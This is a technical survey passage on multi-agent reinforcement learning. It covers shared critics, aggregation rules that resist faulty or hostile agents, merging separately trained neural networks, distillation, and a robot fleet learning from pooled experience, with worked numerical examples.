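In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot learned to walk on 100 terrains, 90 of them hard. On 100 new terrains, its average score was 90.7 with a shared critic, 155.6 with rescaled features and 190.4 with separate outputs. A shared critic with about five times as many parameters still leveled off early, so the gain did not come from size alone.

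The researchers also trained on 200 levels of each of 16 video games from the Procgen benchmark. On new levels, rescaled features raised the average score by 21.2% and separate outputs raised it by 40.8%. The gains varied a lot, and separate outputs did slightly worse than a shared critic in two games.

A test on pole balancing supports their explanation. The index helped when the two environments had different gravity but made no clear difference when gravity was the same. A critic with separate outputs did no better than a shared critic when every sample was sent to the same output.

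Sharing part of the critic still helps. In BipedalWalker, giving each terrain an entirely separate critic made learning much slower, since each critic learned from only one terrain's experience.

Giving only the critic the index can't resolve real conflicts between environments. In the room example, the critic would correctly value door A at 10 in one world and 0 in the other, but a shared policy would still have to choose one door for both. Giving the policy information about its environment would let it choose differently in each. This helped in Jin and colleagues' experiment, which used embeddings, but when Liu and colleagues gave the policy the index in BipedalWalker, scores collapsed on both the training terrains and the new ones. The two experiments used different tasks and learning methods, so it isn't clear why the results differed.

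## A faulty or hostile agent in the pool

The guarantees so far assume that every agent reports its estimates correctly. But a broken sensor can corrupt a robot's estimates, and an attacker can take over an agent or plant false lessons in a shared memory. Researchers model both problems as a Byzantine agent, a member of the pool that may report anything, including different values to different agents. They usually assume the worst case, in which it also knows the algorithm and every other agent's data.

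### One agent that never changes its values

Kar, Moura and Poor introduced QD-learning in 2013 for agents without a central server. Each agent exchanges Q-tables only with its neighbors in a communication network. All agents observe the same states and actions, but each receives a private reward. Together they look for the policy with the highest average reward across the group.

After action a in state s, agent n updates its entry Qₙ(s, a), written Qₙ for short:

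new Qₙ = Qₙ + b × (the sum of Qₗ − Qₙ over all neighbors l) + η × [rₙ + γ × max Qₙ(s′, a′) − Qₙ]

The last term is ordinary Q-learning from the agent's own reward. The middle term pulls the entry toward the neighbors' values, and b sets how strongly.

When honest agents each move their estimates toward the other's by a fraction b of the gap, the changes cancel, so only rewards can change the group's average. For example, if A has 10, B has 6 and b is 0.2, A falls to 9.2 and B rises to 6.8, which keeps their average at 8. But if B never changes its value, A still falls to 9.2, and the average drops to 7.6.

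Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2021) prove in *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning* that a single agent of this kind makes every other agent's table converge to its own. This holds for any number of honest agents, as long as the network connects them all.

The stubborn agent wins because b stays constant while the learning rate η shrinks toward zero. The learning rate has to shrink, or the noise in the rewards would never average out. Suppose an action ends the task with a reward of 10, and an honest agent's only neighbor always reports 0 for it. With b at 0.2, the two pulls balance where η × (10 − Q) = 0.2 × Q:

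| Learning rate | Honest agent's value |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 0.002 | 0.1 |

The agent keeps receiving rewards of 10, but each one changes its estimate less, while the stubborn neighbor's influence stays the same. That neighbor can make any action look best to the whole group by choosing which values to hold.

### Why an exact method can't be safe

Other algorithms have a similar weakness. Xie and colleagues prove that if an algorithm always finds the exact optimum when all agents are honest, one bad agent can steer it to any values without being detected, by following the algorithm perfectly but acting as if its rewards were different.

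For example, suppose an action earns each of four honest agents a reward of 4, and a fifth agent wants the group to believe that the average is −2. It acts as if its own reward were −26, since (4 × 4 − 26)/5 = −2. An honest agent with a reward of −26 would have sent the same messages, and −2 would then have been the correct average.

The proof assumes that rewards are private, that any reward is possible, and that the bad agent knows what the others receive. Relaxing these assumptions limits the damage. If everyone knew that rewards lay between 0 and 10, the fifth agent could move the average by at most 2. The value −26 would be easy to detect if everyone knew that all five agents had the same reward.

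### Outliers that are true

Suppose five robots in one warehouse report the value of a shortcut as 9, 10, 10, 11 and 1000. The mean is 208 and the median is 10. If the last robot has a fault, the median is the better choice.

Now suppose the fifth robot is honest and reports −50 because it alone found a trap on the shortcut. The mean is −2, but the median is still 10, since it discards this accurate report just as it discarded the faulty one. If another route is worth 5, robots that use the mean will avoid the shortcut, and robots that use the median will take it.

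The server is more likely to distinguish a corrupted report from an honest but noisy one if it knows how much evidence each report rests on. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which each agent sends its average result and the number of trials behind it. The server gives each average a margin of error that shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. It then finds the largest group of agents whose ranges all share a point and averages that group's reports, weighted by number of trials.

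Suppose one trip over the shortcut gives a margin of 60. If each robot has made one trip, the report of −50 has a range from −110 to 10. This overlaps the other four ranges, so the server keeps all five reports and gets −2. A report of 1000 has a range from 940 to 1060, so the server drops it. With 100 trips each, the margin is only 6, and the server would drop the −50 as well. Dropping it is reasonable if the robots share an environment, since their averages should not differ that much after so many trips, but both values could be correct if the environments differ.

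To set the margins, the designers need to know in advance how much single results can vary. They also need an upper limit on the number of bad agents.

A bad agent can also exaggerate its number of trials. If one of five robots may be bad, the server caps every count at the third-largest. In general, with up to f bad agents, the cap is the (2f + 1)th-largest count.

This protection can waste good evidence. Suppose four robots have made four trips each and report 10, while an honest fifth has made 100 trips and reports −5. Weighting by the true counts gives an average of −2.9. After the cut, the fifth robot also counts as having made only four trips, and the average is 7. Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can make full use of the best-informed agents' extra data, because a bad agent could make the same claim and the other agents know too little to refute it.

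If fewer than 2f + 1 agents have tried an action, the server can't estimate its value reliably. If the agents have only fixed records and can't explore, the server assigns the action the lowest possible value. This heeds the trap warning, but it would also ignore a lone robot that had found something valuable. If the agents can still explore, the server assigns the action the highest possible value, so they try it themselves. They soon learn whether the trap is real, but if it is, more robots fall into it.

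The averaging rule works if fewer than half of the agents are faulty or hostile, but the guarantees for the learning algorithms built on it require that fewer than about a third are.

### Trimmed means and medians of means

A trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest reports and averages the rest. With f = 1, the reports 9, 10, 10, 11 and 1000 give 10.33. Replacing 1000 with −50 gives 9.67, so the trimmed mean also discards the trap warning. It improves on the median by averaging more of the reports, which cancels more of their random error.

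A bad agent can also choose a less obvious lie. If it reports 11 instead of 1000, the trimmed mean is still 10.33. The spread of the honest reports limits the agent's influence, so the more closely those reports agree, the less harm it can do.

A median of means first divides the agents into buckets. The server averages the reports in each bucket and takes the median of those averages. Suppose nine agents form three buckets:

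| Bucket | Reports | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 10, 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 9, 10, 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 9, 11, 1000 | 340 |

The median of the three averages is 10. Each bad agent can spoil only one bucket, so the result is safe as long as most buckets contain no bad agent. Using larger buckets cancels more random error but leaves fewer buckets, so the group can tolerate fewer bad agents.

Xie and colleagues modify QD-learning to protect it against faulty or hostile agents. Each agent ignores up to F of its neighbors' values above its own and up to F below, starting with the most extreme, and moves its own value toward the rest. This works if no honest agent has more than F bad neighbors and the network has enough links that no group of agents is too isolated. If every agent is linked to every other, the method can tolerate just under a quarter of them being faulty or hostile.

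The honest agents then learn values within R of the best values for their average reward. R is the largest gap between the values that any two of them would learn alone, so it depends on how much their private rewards differ. If the rewards differ by at most 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, R is at most 1. Where the actions' true values are at least 2R apart, the agents still learn the best action. If all honest agents have the same rewards, R is zero and they learn the best values exactly.

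### Gathering more evidence before each report

Bad agents do less harm when the honest reports agree, so agents can protect themselves by gathering more samples before they report. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) uses this idea in an algorithm called Robust Fed-Q. As in Fed-DVR-Q, each agent averages a large batch of samples for every state-action pair before the shared Q-table changes. The server then combines the agents' reports with a median of means and moves its table part of the way toward the result.

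Drawing 10,000 samples per pair makes the spread of the honest reports 100 times smaller than drawing one.

With K agents, T samples of each pair per agent and a share p of bad agents, the final error is at most on the order of

1 / ((1 − γ)^2.5 × √(K × T)) + √p / ((1 − γ)^2.5 × √T)

leaving out constants and logarithms. With no bad agents, this matches the bound for ordinary federated Q-learning. Both terms go to zero as each agent gathers more data, so the method recovers the exact optimum in the limit.

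The second term, which comes from the bad agents, doesn't shrink as the pool grows. If 1% of agents are bad, it is a tenth of the error bound for one agent learning alone. The two terms are equal at 100 agents, and in larger pools the second term makes up most of the bound.

The number of rounds is on the order of log(K × T)/(1 − γ), so squaring the total amount of data, K × T, only doubles the number of rounds. Fed-DVR-Q needs about the same number, but its guarantee assumes that all agents are honest.

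All agents here have the same environment and rewards, so a bad agent can't pass off a false reward as a private one, and the impossibility result for QD-learning doesn't apply. The method also needs a trustworthy server, a limit on the share of bad agents, and a simulator that can sample any state-action pair.

Maity and Mitra describe the problem for any share of bad agents below half, but their proof requires a share below one in 16 and a large pool. Their simulation had ten states, five actions and 25,000 samples per state-action pair. For a task of that size, the proof requires about 1,300 agents if none are bad and 6,500 if 5% are. The simulation had at most 1,000 agents, 10% of them bad, so the proof did not cover it. Robust Fed-Q still settled near the correct values, while plain averaging produced large errors.

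### Learning from real paths

In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, Maity and Mitra (2026) adapt the method to agents without a simulator and call the result Robust Async-Fed-Q. Each agent averages its results for each state-action pair it visited during the round, and the server combines the reports with a trimmed mean. This replaces √p with roughly p in the error bound, so with 1% bad agents, the error term they contribute falls from 10% of the single-agent bound to about 2%.

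Maity and Mitra prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of p/√T, even if the server receives every raw reward, so little room for improvement remains. As with Robust Fed-Q, the error caused by bad agents vanishes as each agent gathers more data.

Gathering more evidence can also keep a true warning from being filtered out. Suppose the shortcut earns 10 on 95% of trips and loses 300 on the rest, so its true value is −5.5. After ten trips each, about 60% of the robots have never hit the trap and report 10, so the median of a large group is 10. After 100 trips each, fewer than 1% have never hit it, and the typical report is −5.5. Filtering now keeps the warning because nearly every honest robot has found the trap.

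This doesn't help if only one robot can reach the trap. Maity and Mitra allow agents to cover different parts of the environment, but many agents must visit each entry, and fewer than half of those can be bad. For a table of 4,000 entries, ten billion moves per agent and a 5% chance of failure, their condition requires at least 75 agents per entry, so it offers no guarantee for a discovery made by only one agent.

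In experiments, one bad agent in a thousand made plain averaging useless. With ten in a thousand, the trimmed method's largest error was still about 0.01. With a fixed number of samples, about 40 rounds worked best. Fewer rounds gave the agents too few chances to improve the table, while more rounds left too few samples for each report.

Some of the proof's safeguards can do harm when data is limited. An agent's consecutive moves resemble one another, so the proof uses only moves far enough apart to be almost independent. In one test, this meant keeping one move in 140, which left 60 of each agent's 8,400 moves. The error was 4.98 with those 60 moves and 0.02 with all 8,400.

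### Checking the messages instead of the values

In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) study QD-learning when the agents are honest but an attacker can alter or block messages on up to F of the links between them in each round of communication. In their method, FRQD-learning, agents check whether a value arrived unaltered, without judging whether it is plausible.

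Each agent sends its value to its neighbors, which pass it on to their neighbors. Another agent can therefore receive several copies of the value by different routes, and it accepts the value only if at least 3F + 1 copies match.

Suppose F is 1. In the first round, one bad link can give a false value to the agents at both ends, and both then pass it on. In the second round, a bad link can add one more false copy. That makes at most three false copies, so four matching copies must be genuine. The attacker can likewise spoil three of the routes between two agents, two in the first round and one in the second, so the agents need seven separate routes of at most two steps to be sure that four genuine copies arrive.

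Any two agents in the network must have either at least 6F + 1 such routes or none, and the pairs with enough routes must connect the whole group. Either both agents in a pair accept each other's value, or neither does, so the pulls between honest agents still cancel and all the agents converge to the exact optimum.

Trimming can upset this balance. One agent may discard a neighbor's value as extreme while the neighbor keeps the first agent's value. The group's average then drifts, even though both agents are honest.

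Lee and Panagou tested both approaches on ten agents that had to choose which pair of robots should do each of six tasks. The network had 42 links, and one of them was corrupted in each round. The agents found the best pair for all six tasks with FRQD-learning, but chose the wrong pair for four of them with the trimmed version of QD-learning.

An honest report of −50 passes this check as easily as a report of 10, so a rare finding is kept. A false report from a faulty or hostile agent also passes, because all copies of it match. FRQD-learning therefore guarantees nothing if the pool contains even one such agent.

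| Method | What it tolerates | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| QD-learning with trimming | Up to F bad neighbors per honest agent | Values within R of the optimum |
| Robust Fed-Q | Fewer than 1 in 16 agents bad | Exact optimum with unlimited data |
| Robust Async-Fed-Q | Fewer than half of the agents bad | Exact optimum with unlimited data |
| FRQD-learning | F bad links per round, no bad agents | Exact optimum with unlimited data |

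### Honest agents that count for nothing

Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) consider agents with different rewards that try to compute a fixed policy's value, averaged over the honest agents. They prove in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* that no algorithm can guarantee the exact value if even one agent may be faulty or hostile.

Suppose four agents receive constant rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average reward of the honest agents is 3 if the first agent is bad and 2 if the last one is. In both cases, the bad agent may follow the algorithm, so the second and third agents see the same messages and must reach the same answer, which is wrong in at least one case.

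The problem remains even though the excluded agent has done nothing wrong, because a bad agent that only pretended to have a reward of 1 would send the same messages.

This differs from the setting of Robust Fed-Q, where all agents have the same rewards, so the correct answer does not depend on which agent is bad.

Hairi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee even a weighted average that includes every honest agent. With up to f bad agents, any algorithm can leave at least f honest agents with no influence.

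For example, suppose four agents have rewards 1, 2, 2 and 4, and one of them may be bad. If the agent with 4 is bad, any weighted average of the honest rewards lies between 1 and 2. If the agent with 1 is bad, it lies between 2 and 4. The agents in the middle can't tell these cases apart, so the only safe answer is 2, which is in both ranges. If the agent with 4 was the bad one, the honest agent with 1 has had no influence on that answer.

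The result holds even if every agent can communicate with every other and fewer than a third are faulty or hostile. For this case, Hairi and colleagues propose an algorithm in which each agent takes a trimmed mean of the values it receives. They prove that if each agent estimates values with a single adjustable number, the honest agents come to agree on that number, though it may keep changing. In a test with ten agents, two of them malicious, and 40 adjustable numbers per agent, trimming performed best overall among six ways of combining the reports.

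## Combining neural networks trained separately

Averaging two Q-tables averages their values, but in a neural network each value depends on many weights. Averaging the weights of two networks can therefore produce a useless network, even if both originals were accurate.

### Why averaging weights does not average values

Suppose a state consists of one number, x, and its correct value is also x. A small network can learn this with two rectified hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. The network then multiplies each unit's output by an output weight and adds up the results.

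| | Input weights | Output weights | Value when x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 3 |
| Network B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 3 |
| Averaged weights | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In network A, the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. In network B, the units have swapped roles. Both networks output x for every input x, so the average of their outputs is also x. But averaging their weights cancels them out, so the merged network gives every state a value of 0.

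Reordering the hidden units within a layer doesn't change what a network computes, as long as each unit keeps its own weights. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total for a network with three layers of 512 units at about 10³⁴⁹⁸. Two networks that start from different random weights will almost certainly end up with their units in different orders.

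Researchers measure the resulting damage by computing the loss along a straight line from one network's weights to the other's. The loss barrier is the highest loss along that line minus the average loss of the two original networks. In the example, a network a quarter of the way from A to B outputs x/4, and one halfway outputs 0. If the loss is the squared error at x = 3, the barrier is 9.

Large loss barriers between separately trained networks are normal. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares all 1,225 pairs among 50 networks trained separately on one problem in number theory. Each network was about 99% accurate, but accuracy at the worst point on the straight line between two networks' weights averaged only 44%. Loss did not stay low along this line for any pair.

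### Matching the units before averaging

Swapping network B's two units makes its weights identical to A's, and averaging then works. In a large network, the difficulty is finding the right order. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three methods:

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the units that respond most alike.
- Weight matching pairs units that have similar weights. The best order for one layer depends on the layers next to it, so the algorithm reorders one layer at a time until it finds no further improvement.
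- The third method searches directly for an order that gives the averaged network a low loss. It worked best but took far more computation.

Weight matching suits agents that can't share their experience, because it needs no data. It also takes only seconds and did nearly as well as the third method.

Matching removed the barrier between small networks that recognize handwritten digits. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it lowered the barrier by 67%. On CIFAR-10, a simpler set of photographs, the barrier disappeared only when the networks had many more units per layer than usual. Ainsworth and colleagues failed to find good matches early in training, so the method may not help agents pool partly trained networks.

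One of their tests resembles pooling between agents with different experience. They split a set of images from 100 classes between two networks. One trained on 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% from the other 50, and the second trained on the remainder. After matching, the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original, though not a higher accuracy. It did worse than averaging the two networks' outputs, but used half the memory and computation.

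In a larger pool, every network could be matched to one reference network. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) tests this by matching networks A and B to a third network, C. The barrier between A and B fell as the networks got wider, but stayed higher than when A and B were matched directly.

Matched units rarely respond identically, so averaging them weakens their signal. If the outputs of two matched units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their average has a variance of only 0.75. Later layers can weaken the signal further. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) credits Jordan and colleagues with discovering that signals can weaken even after matching, and with a repair that restores their strength.

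### Errors of scale

Reordering hidden units can't fix a difference in the scale of their weights. Suppose two networks each have one hidden unit and both output x for positive inputs x. The first has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1. The second has an input weight of 10 and an output weight of 0.1. Averaging gives weights of 5.5 and 0.55, so the merged network outputs about 3x.

Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, prove that such differences can make the barrier arbitrarily high, even if the merging method can reorder the last hidden layer. The proof relies on weights that can grow without limit, and ordinary training may rarely reach such extreme solutions. Zhao and colleagues still advise checking whether the loss stays low along the straight line between two networks before averaging them.

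A scaling error can be harmless in a network that only has to pick the best option, because tripling every score leaves the ranking unchanged. It does more harm in a value network. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now or move to a state worth 4. If the merged network values that state at 12, the agent makes the wrong choice. Bootstrapping would also add correct rewards to future values that are three times too high.

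The same problem affects *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025), which found that very wide networks can merge well without any matching. Averaging pairs of image classifiers with 32 times the usual number of units per layer produced networks whose accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than the originals' without matching and 5.1 points lower with it.

In such wide networks, the weights that one network learned barely respond to the features that the other produces. The two can therefore share one set of weights without much interference, but each contributes at reduced strength. With equal averaging and L layers, the merged output is approximately

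(1/2)^(L−1) × the average of the two original outputs

If two three-layer value networks estimate 8 and 6, their average is 7, but a merged network that followed this formula would output 1.75, a quarter of that. In a classifier, the shrinkage doesn't change which label is chosen, and Ito and colleagues corrected the classifiers' confidence with a single scaling factor. A value network would need a similar correction, fitted on states whose values are already known.

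The experiments used only small image datasets. The method also failed with weaker weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. Weight decay tends to produce weight matrices that use only a few independent directions, which leaves room for a second network.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, remain difficult to merge after separate training. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports a clear barrier between two of them even after aligning them with a procedure that does more than reorder units. Adding a bend to the path between them lowered the barrier a lot, but this only shows that good networks exist somewhere between the two originals. The plain average of the originals can still be bad.

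### Starting from the same network

Merging is much easier if the networks begin as copies of one trained network. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), low-loss straight lines between the networks' weights are common when the networks share an early part of their training or when their units have been matched.

Copies start with their units in the same order and on the same scale, and moderate further training usually preserves this. The remaining error is easy to calculate for a single unit with input weight a and output weight w. For positive inputs, the average of two networks' outputs differs from the output of the averaged network by

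(a₁ − a₂) × (w₁ − w₂) / 4

times the input. Suppose two copies start with both weights at 1, and training raises both weights to 1.2 in the first copy only. The copies multiply their input by 1.44 and 1, which average 1.22. The merged network multiplies it by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so the error is only 0.01. In the earlier example with weights of 10 and 0.1, the same formula gives an error of about 2.

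Developers usually write such a merger in terms of what each copy learned. *ACLArena* (2026) gives the general form:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + λ_K(θ_K − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting network, θₖ is the k-th copy after training, and λₖ sets how much of that copy's change to keep. The difference θₖ − θ₀ is the copy's task vector. If every λₖ is 1/K, this is plain averaging.

Repeated averaging gives agents a common starting point in every round. One-shot merging has this advantage only if the agents began from the same network and didn't drift too far. Even then, merging can fail. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on language models that had learned to generalize in different ways, where the loss rose along the straight line between the models' weights.

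### Merging agents trained for different jobs

Most recent work on merging agents combines policies, which determine the probability of each next piece of text in a language model or the movements of a robot. A good result for either does not show that the same method would preserve accurate value estimates.

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi et al., 2026) studied three agents that other researchers had trained from the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using reinforcement learning. One specialized in coding, one in using software tools, and one in remembering long texts. Training had changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, compared with 46.2% of the tool agent's and 54.3% of the memory agent's.

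Some weights had changed in only one of the three agents. If training raises a weight by 0.03 in the coding agent and leaves it unchanged in the other two, averaging keeps an increase of only 0.01. The same dilution slowed the maze agents with separate Q-tables, but they could revisit an entry in later rounds, whereas one-shot merging makes the reduction permanent.

In tests, when weight changes made by only one agent were shrunk to a third of their size, performance in that agent's specialty fell sharply. At full size, these changes did almost no harm to the other skills. Yuan and colleagues therefore designed Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), which keeps them in full. Where several agents changed the same weight, RAM averages only those agents' changes.

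A variant called RAM+ also enlarges the unique changes, to make up for what averaging removes from the shared ones. It multiplies them by

1 + 0.1 × the smaller of 2 and (number of shared changes / number of unique changes)

Only 6.3% of the coding agent's changes are unique, so the ratio of shared to unique changes is about 15. This is above the limit of 2, so RAM+ uses 2 and multiplies the unique changes by 1.2.

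*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) later tested RAM against its own method, ISO-Merger, on specialists in the same three fields. ISO-Merger splits each weight matrix into directions and the strength of each direction. The paper found that reinforcement learning mostly changes the directions, so ISO-Merger combines the specialists' directions and keeps the original strengths.

The table gives average scores from both studies. Task arithmetic adds up scaled task vectors, while TIES first drops small changes and resolves conflicts between increases and decreases. In the second row, each specialist is tested only in its own field.

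| Method | 12 tests by Yuan and colleagues | 10 tests by Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best single specialist | 57.77 | 60.80 |
| Each specialist in its own field | 64.43 | 63.00 |
| Task arithmetic | 58.28 | 61.89 |
| TIES | 60.02 | 62.37 |
| RAM | 64.82 | 62.88 |
| RAM+ | 66.55 | Not tested |
| ISO-Merger | Not tested | 63.80 |

The best merged models did slightly better than three separate specialists while using a third of the memory. RAM's lead over task arithmetic was 6.5 points in the first study but only 1.0 in the second, so the benefit of avoiding dilution seems to depend on the tests and settings. The RAM+ multiplier of 0.1 was the best of the values tried on these same 12 tests, so RAM+ may score lower on new ones.

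Zhu and colleagues also merged a coding specialist and a mathematics specialist, both trained from a smaller model. ISO-Merger scored 44.38, compared with 43.52 for TIES and 43.51 for RAM.

Merging can fail more dramatically for robot policies. In *Train Together or Merge Later?*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) merged specialists for 18 simulated kitchen tasks, all trained from copies of one robot model. At first, training could also change each specialist's action interface, the part that converts between physical movements and the network's internal numbers. If training doubles the numbers at the interface, the hidden layers can learn to halve them. Averaging the interfaces and the hidden layers separately stops these changes from cancelling out, as it did with the weights of 10 and 0.1.

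When the interface was allowed to change during training, four standard merging methods succeeded in 17.0% of attempts on average. When Zhang and colleagues kept the original interface fixed, the average rose to 52.8%. The specialists performed about equally well either way, so testing them individually would not have revealed the problem. In one test, a robot controlled by a merged network with averaged interfaces drifted 54 cm from its starting position, while one with the fixed interface stayed within 0.1 cm.

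Zhang and colleagues also developed PolicyWeave, which receives the scene and the instruction before choosing which specialists to merge. The table compares success rates after supervised training on demonstrations and after further reinforcement learning.

| Method | Demonstrations only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 65.6% | 76.2% |
| PolicyWeave | 64.7% | 74.1% |
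| Plain weight averaging | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| One policy trained on all tasks | 58.1% | 60.7% |

Reinforcement learning improved the specialists by 10.6 points. PolicyWeave kept most of that gain, while plain averaging kept only 2.7 points. Training one policy on all the tasks gained only 2.6 points, even though it used about as many reinforcement-learning steps as the specialists combined.

PolicyWeave's success is only partly evidence that merging works, because the method often picks a single specialist. In a separate set of ten long tasks, it used an average of 1.08 specialists per attempt and succeeded 75.4% of the time. Always using the top-ranked specialist succeeded 73.2% of the time, and always merging the top two succeeded 66.2% of the time. In the few attempts where PolicyWeave merged several specialists, it succeeded 63.6% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the top-ranked specialist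 alone.

### Direct tests on value networks

Fewer studies merge networks that output values. Jin and colleagues tested DQNAvg, in which agents repeatedly average the weights of networks that estimate Q-values. A related method, DDPGAvg, averages both the critics and the policy networks. They used the same tasks as in their test of private embeddings, with a different pole or leg length for each agent.

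Repeated averaging produced better policies than one-shot merging and than a typical agent trained alone. It also did better in new environments with different pole or leg lengths. These tests measured how well the agents acted, not the accuracy of their value estimates. They also don't separate the effect of mismatched weights from that of different environments, and differences between environments can make one-shot merging fail even with exact value tables.

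*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) merges value models that guide a language model as it generates text. Each value model scores possible continuations on one objective, such as factual accuracy or relevance. Users set how much each objective matters, and the system averages the value models' weights in those proportions.

Xie and colleagues found that value models trained for different objectives can be connected by straight lines in weight space along which loss stays low. One merged model can therefore replace several separate ones, which saves memory and time. This is direct evidence that merging can work for value models, but the average is a compromise between objectives. Merging for this purpose differs from combining several estimates of the same quantity to reduce error.

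A developer can check a merged value network by running it and the original networks on the same states. If the originals estimate a state's value at 8 and 6 and the merged network gives 1.75 instead of 7, merging has failed to average their estimates. This check needs sample states but no rewards, and it doesn't show whether 7 is the correct value.

### Averaging outputs or training a student

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to keep all the networks and average their outputs. The networks in such an ensemble don't need a common starting point or matched units, and they can have different designs. The ensemble averages their values exactly, as tabular averaging does. But it requires storing every network and running each one for every estimate, so ten networks need ten times the memory and computation of one.

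Distillation replaces the ensemble with a single new network, the student. The developer runs the original networks, or teachers, on a set of states and trains the student to reproduce their value estimates. As with an ensemble, the teachers can have any design. After training, only the student has to be run, which takes no more compute than any other single network of its size.

If ten teachers each label 100,000 states, the labeling takes a million evaluations. Using a student the same size as one teacher instead of the ensemble saves nine evaluations per use, so the savings equal the labeling computation after about 111,000 uses. Training the student takes additional computation, which raises that number.

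Distillation also needs suitable states for training the student. If the agents' records are private, these states have to come from a simulator or another source. On states unlike those it was trained on, the student may give values that match none of its teachers' values, even if the teachers all agree.

Language model developers often use on-policy distillation, in which the student produces its own attempts and learns from the teachers' responses to them. This covers the situations the student encounters, but requires new attempts and further training. Zhu and colleagues designed ISO-Merger to avoid both. They compared it only with other methods that need no data, so their scores don't show whether distillation would have done better.

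| Method | Cost of each estimate | What it needs | If the originals disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights | One network | The same design and compatible weights | The result may lie outside the range of their values |
| Averaging outputs | All the networks | No further data or training | Gives the average and can also report the spread |
| Distillation | One student | States, teacher labels and training | Depends on how the developer combines the labels |

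The two warehouse robots show what happens when teachers disagree. They valued the left turn at 7.8 and 2. An ensemble gives it the average, 4.9, but can also report the gap of 5.8 and prompt a robot to try that turn again. A student trained to minimize the squared error to both teachers learns 4.9 as well, since that value minimizes

(v − 7.8)² + (v − 2)²

Unless the developer also trains it to predict the gap, the student has no record of the disagreement.

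Distillation can use better labels than a plain average. If the developer knows that the first robot has far more experience at the junction, the student can learn 7.8 there and follow the second robot's estimates elsewhere. An ensemble can do the same by weighting the robots' estimates differently in different states, but averaging the networks' parameters doesn't allow this.

Averaging the actions of two teacher policies can produce a policy worse than either. Suppose one robot steers 30 degrees left around a pillar and another steers 30 degrees right. A student trained on the average steers straight into the pillar. If the student instead learns a probability for each direction, it goes left half the time and right half the time, and avoids the pillar either way.

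## Robot fleets that pool experience

Merging robots' networks after separate training can lose much of what each one learned. A fleet can avoid merging by sending its raw experience to one central learner, which trains a single policy and returns it to every robot. But differences between the robots remain in the training data, because the robots met different situations and may respond differently to the same command.

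### One critic for 16 robots

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. The policy is a large neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs one second of movement at a time. Four of its eight tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four took three to five minutes each and consisted of making tea, making fruit juice, making cocktails and packing shoes into a box.

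Training began with 652 hours of previously recorded data from human demonstrations, runs by earlier policies, and sessions in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail. About a third of the data came from failures. The robots then worked for four hours while the policy kept improving, and together they added about 60 hours of experience. Every run went into one shared store, including any stretch where a human operator had taken over.

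A run earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. From these rewards, a critic learned a value estimate for each one-second movement. The target for each update was

reward + 0.997 × (a quantile of the values in the next state)

The 0.997 is the discount for one second. A second network predicts the distribution of the critic's values over the movements that robots recorded in that state, and the 0.9 quantile is the level that 90% of those values don't exceed. This quantile replaces the maximum in Q-learning, which would also cover movements that no robot had tried. The critic's estimates for those movements can be far too high.

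A four-minute task contains 240 one-second movements, so it takes at least 240 of these updates for a success to affect the values at the start. To speed this up, Wang and colleagues used steps of ten movements when they trained on the old records of long tasks. They returned to single movements once the robots were running, because longer steps worked less well. The researchers suspect that longer steps too often mixed the robot's movements with an operator's. If a robot drops a lid and an operator rescues the run, a ten-movement step can give the drop credit for the operator's recovery.

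They compared the method with three others. The first only imitated the demonstrations. The second, HG-DAgger, also imitated human corrections and successful runs. The third, RECAP, was introduced in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) and learns a value function from how recorded runs ended. It labels an action as good if the run then went better than predicted, and trains the policy with that label as an extra input. When the trained policy is used, the label is always set to "good".

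| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, old records only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, with the fleet | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The grocery scores are the share of runs that succeeded. On the long tasks, human graders scored each step and gave half credit for a step that needed a second try, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean 91% of runs succeeded.

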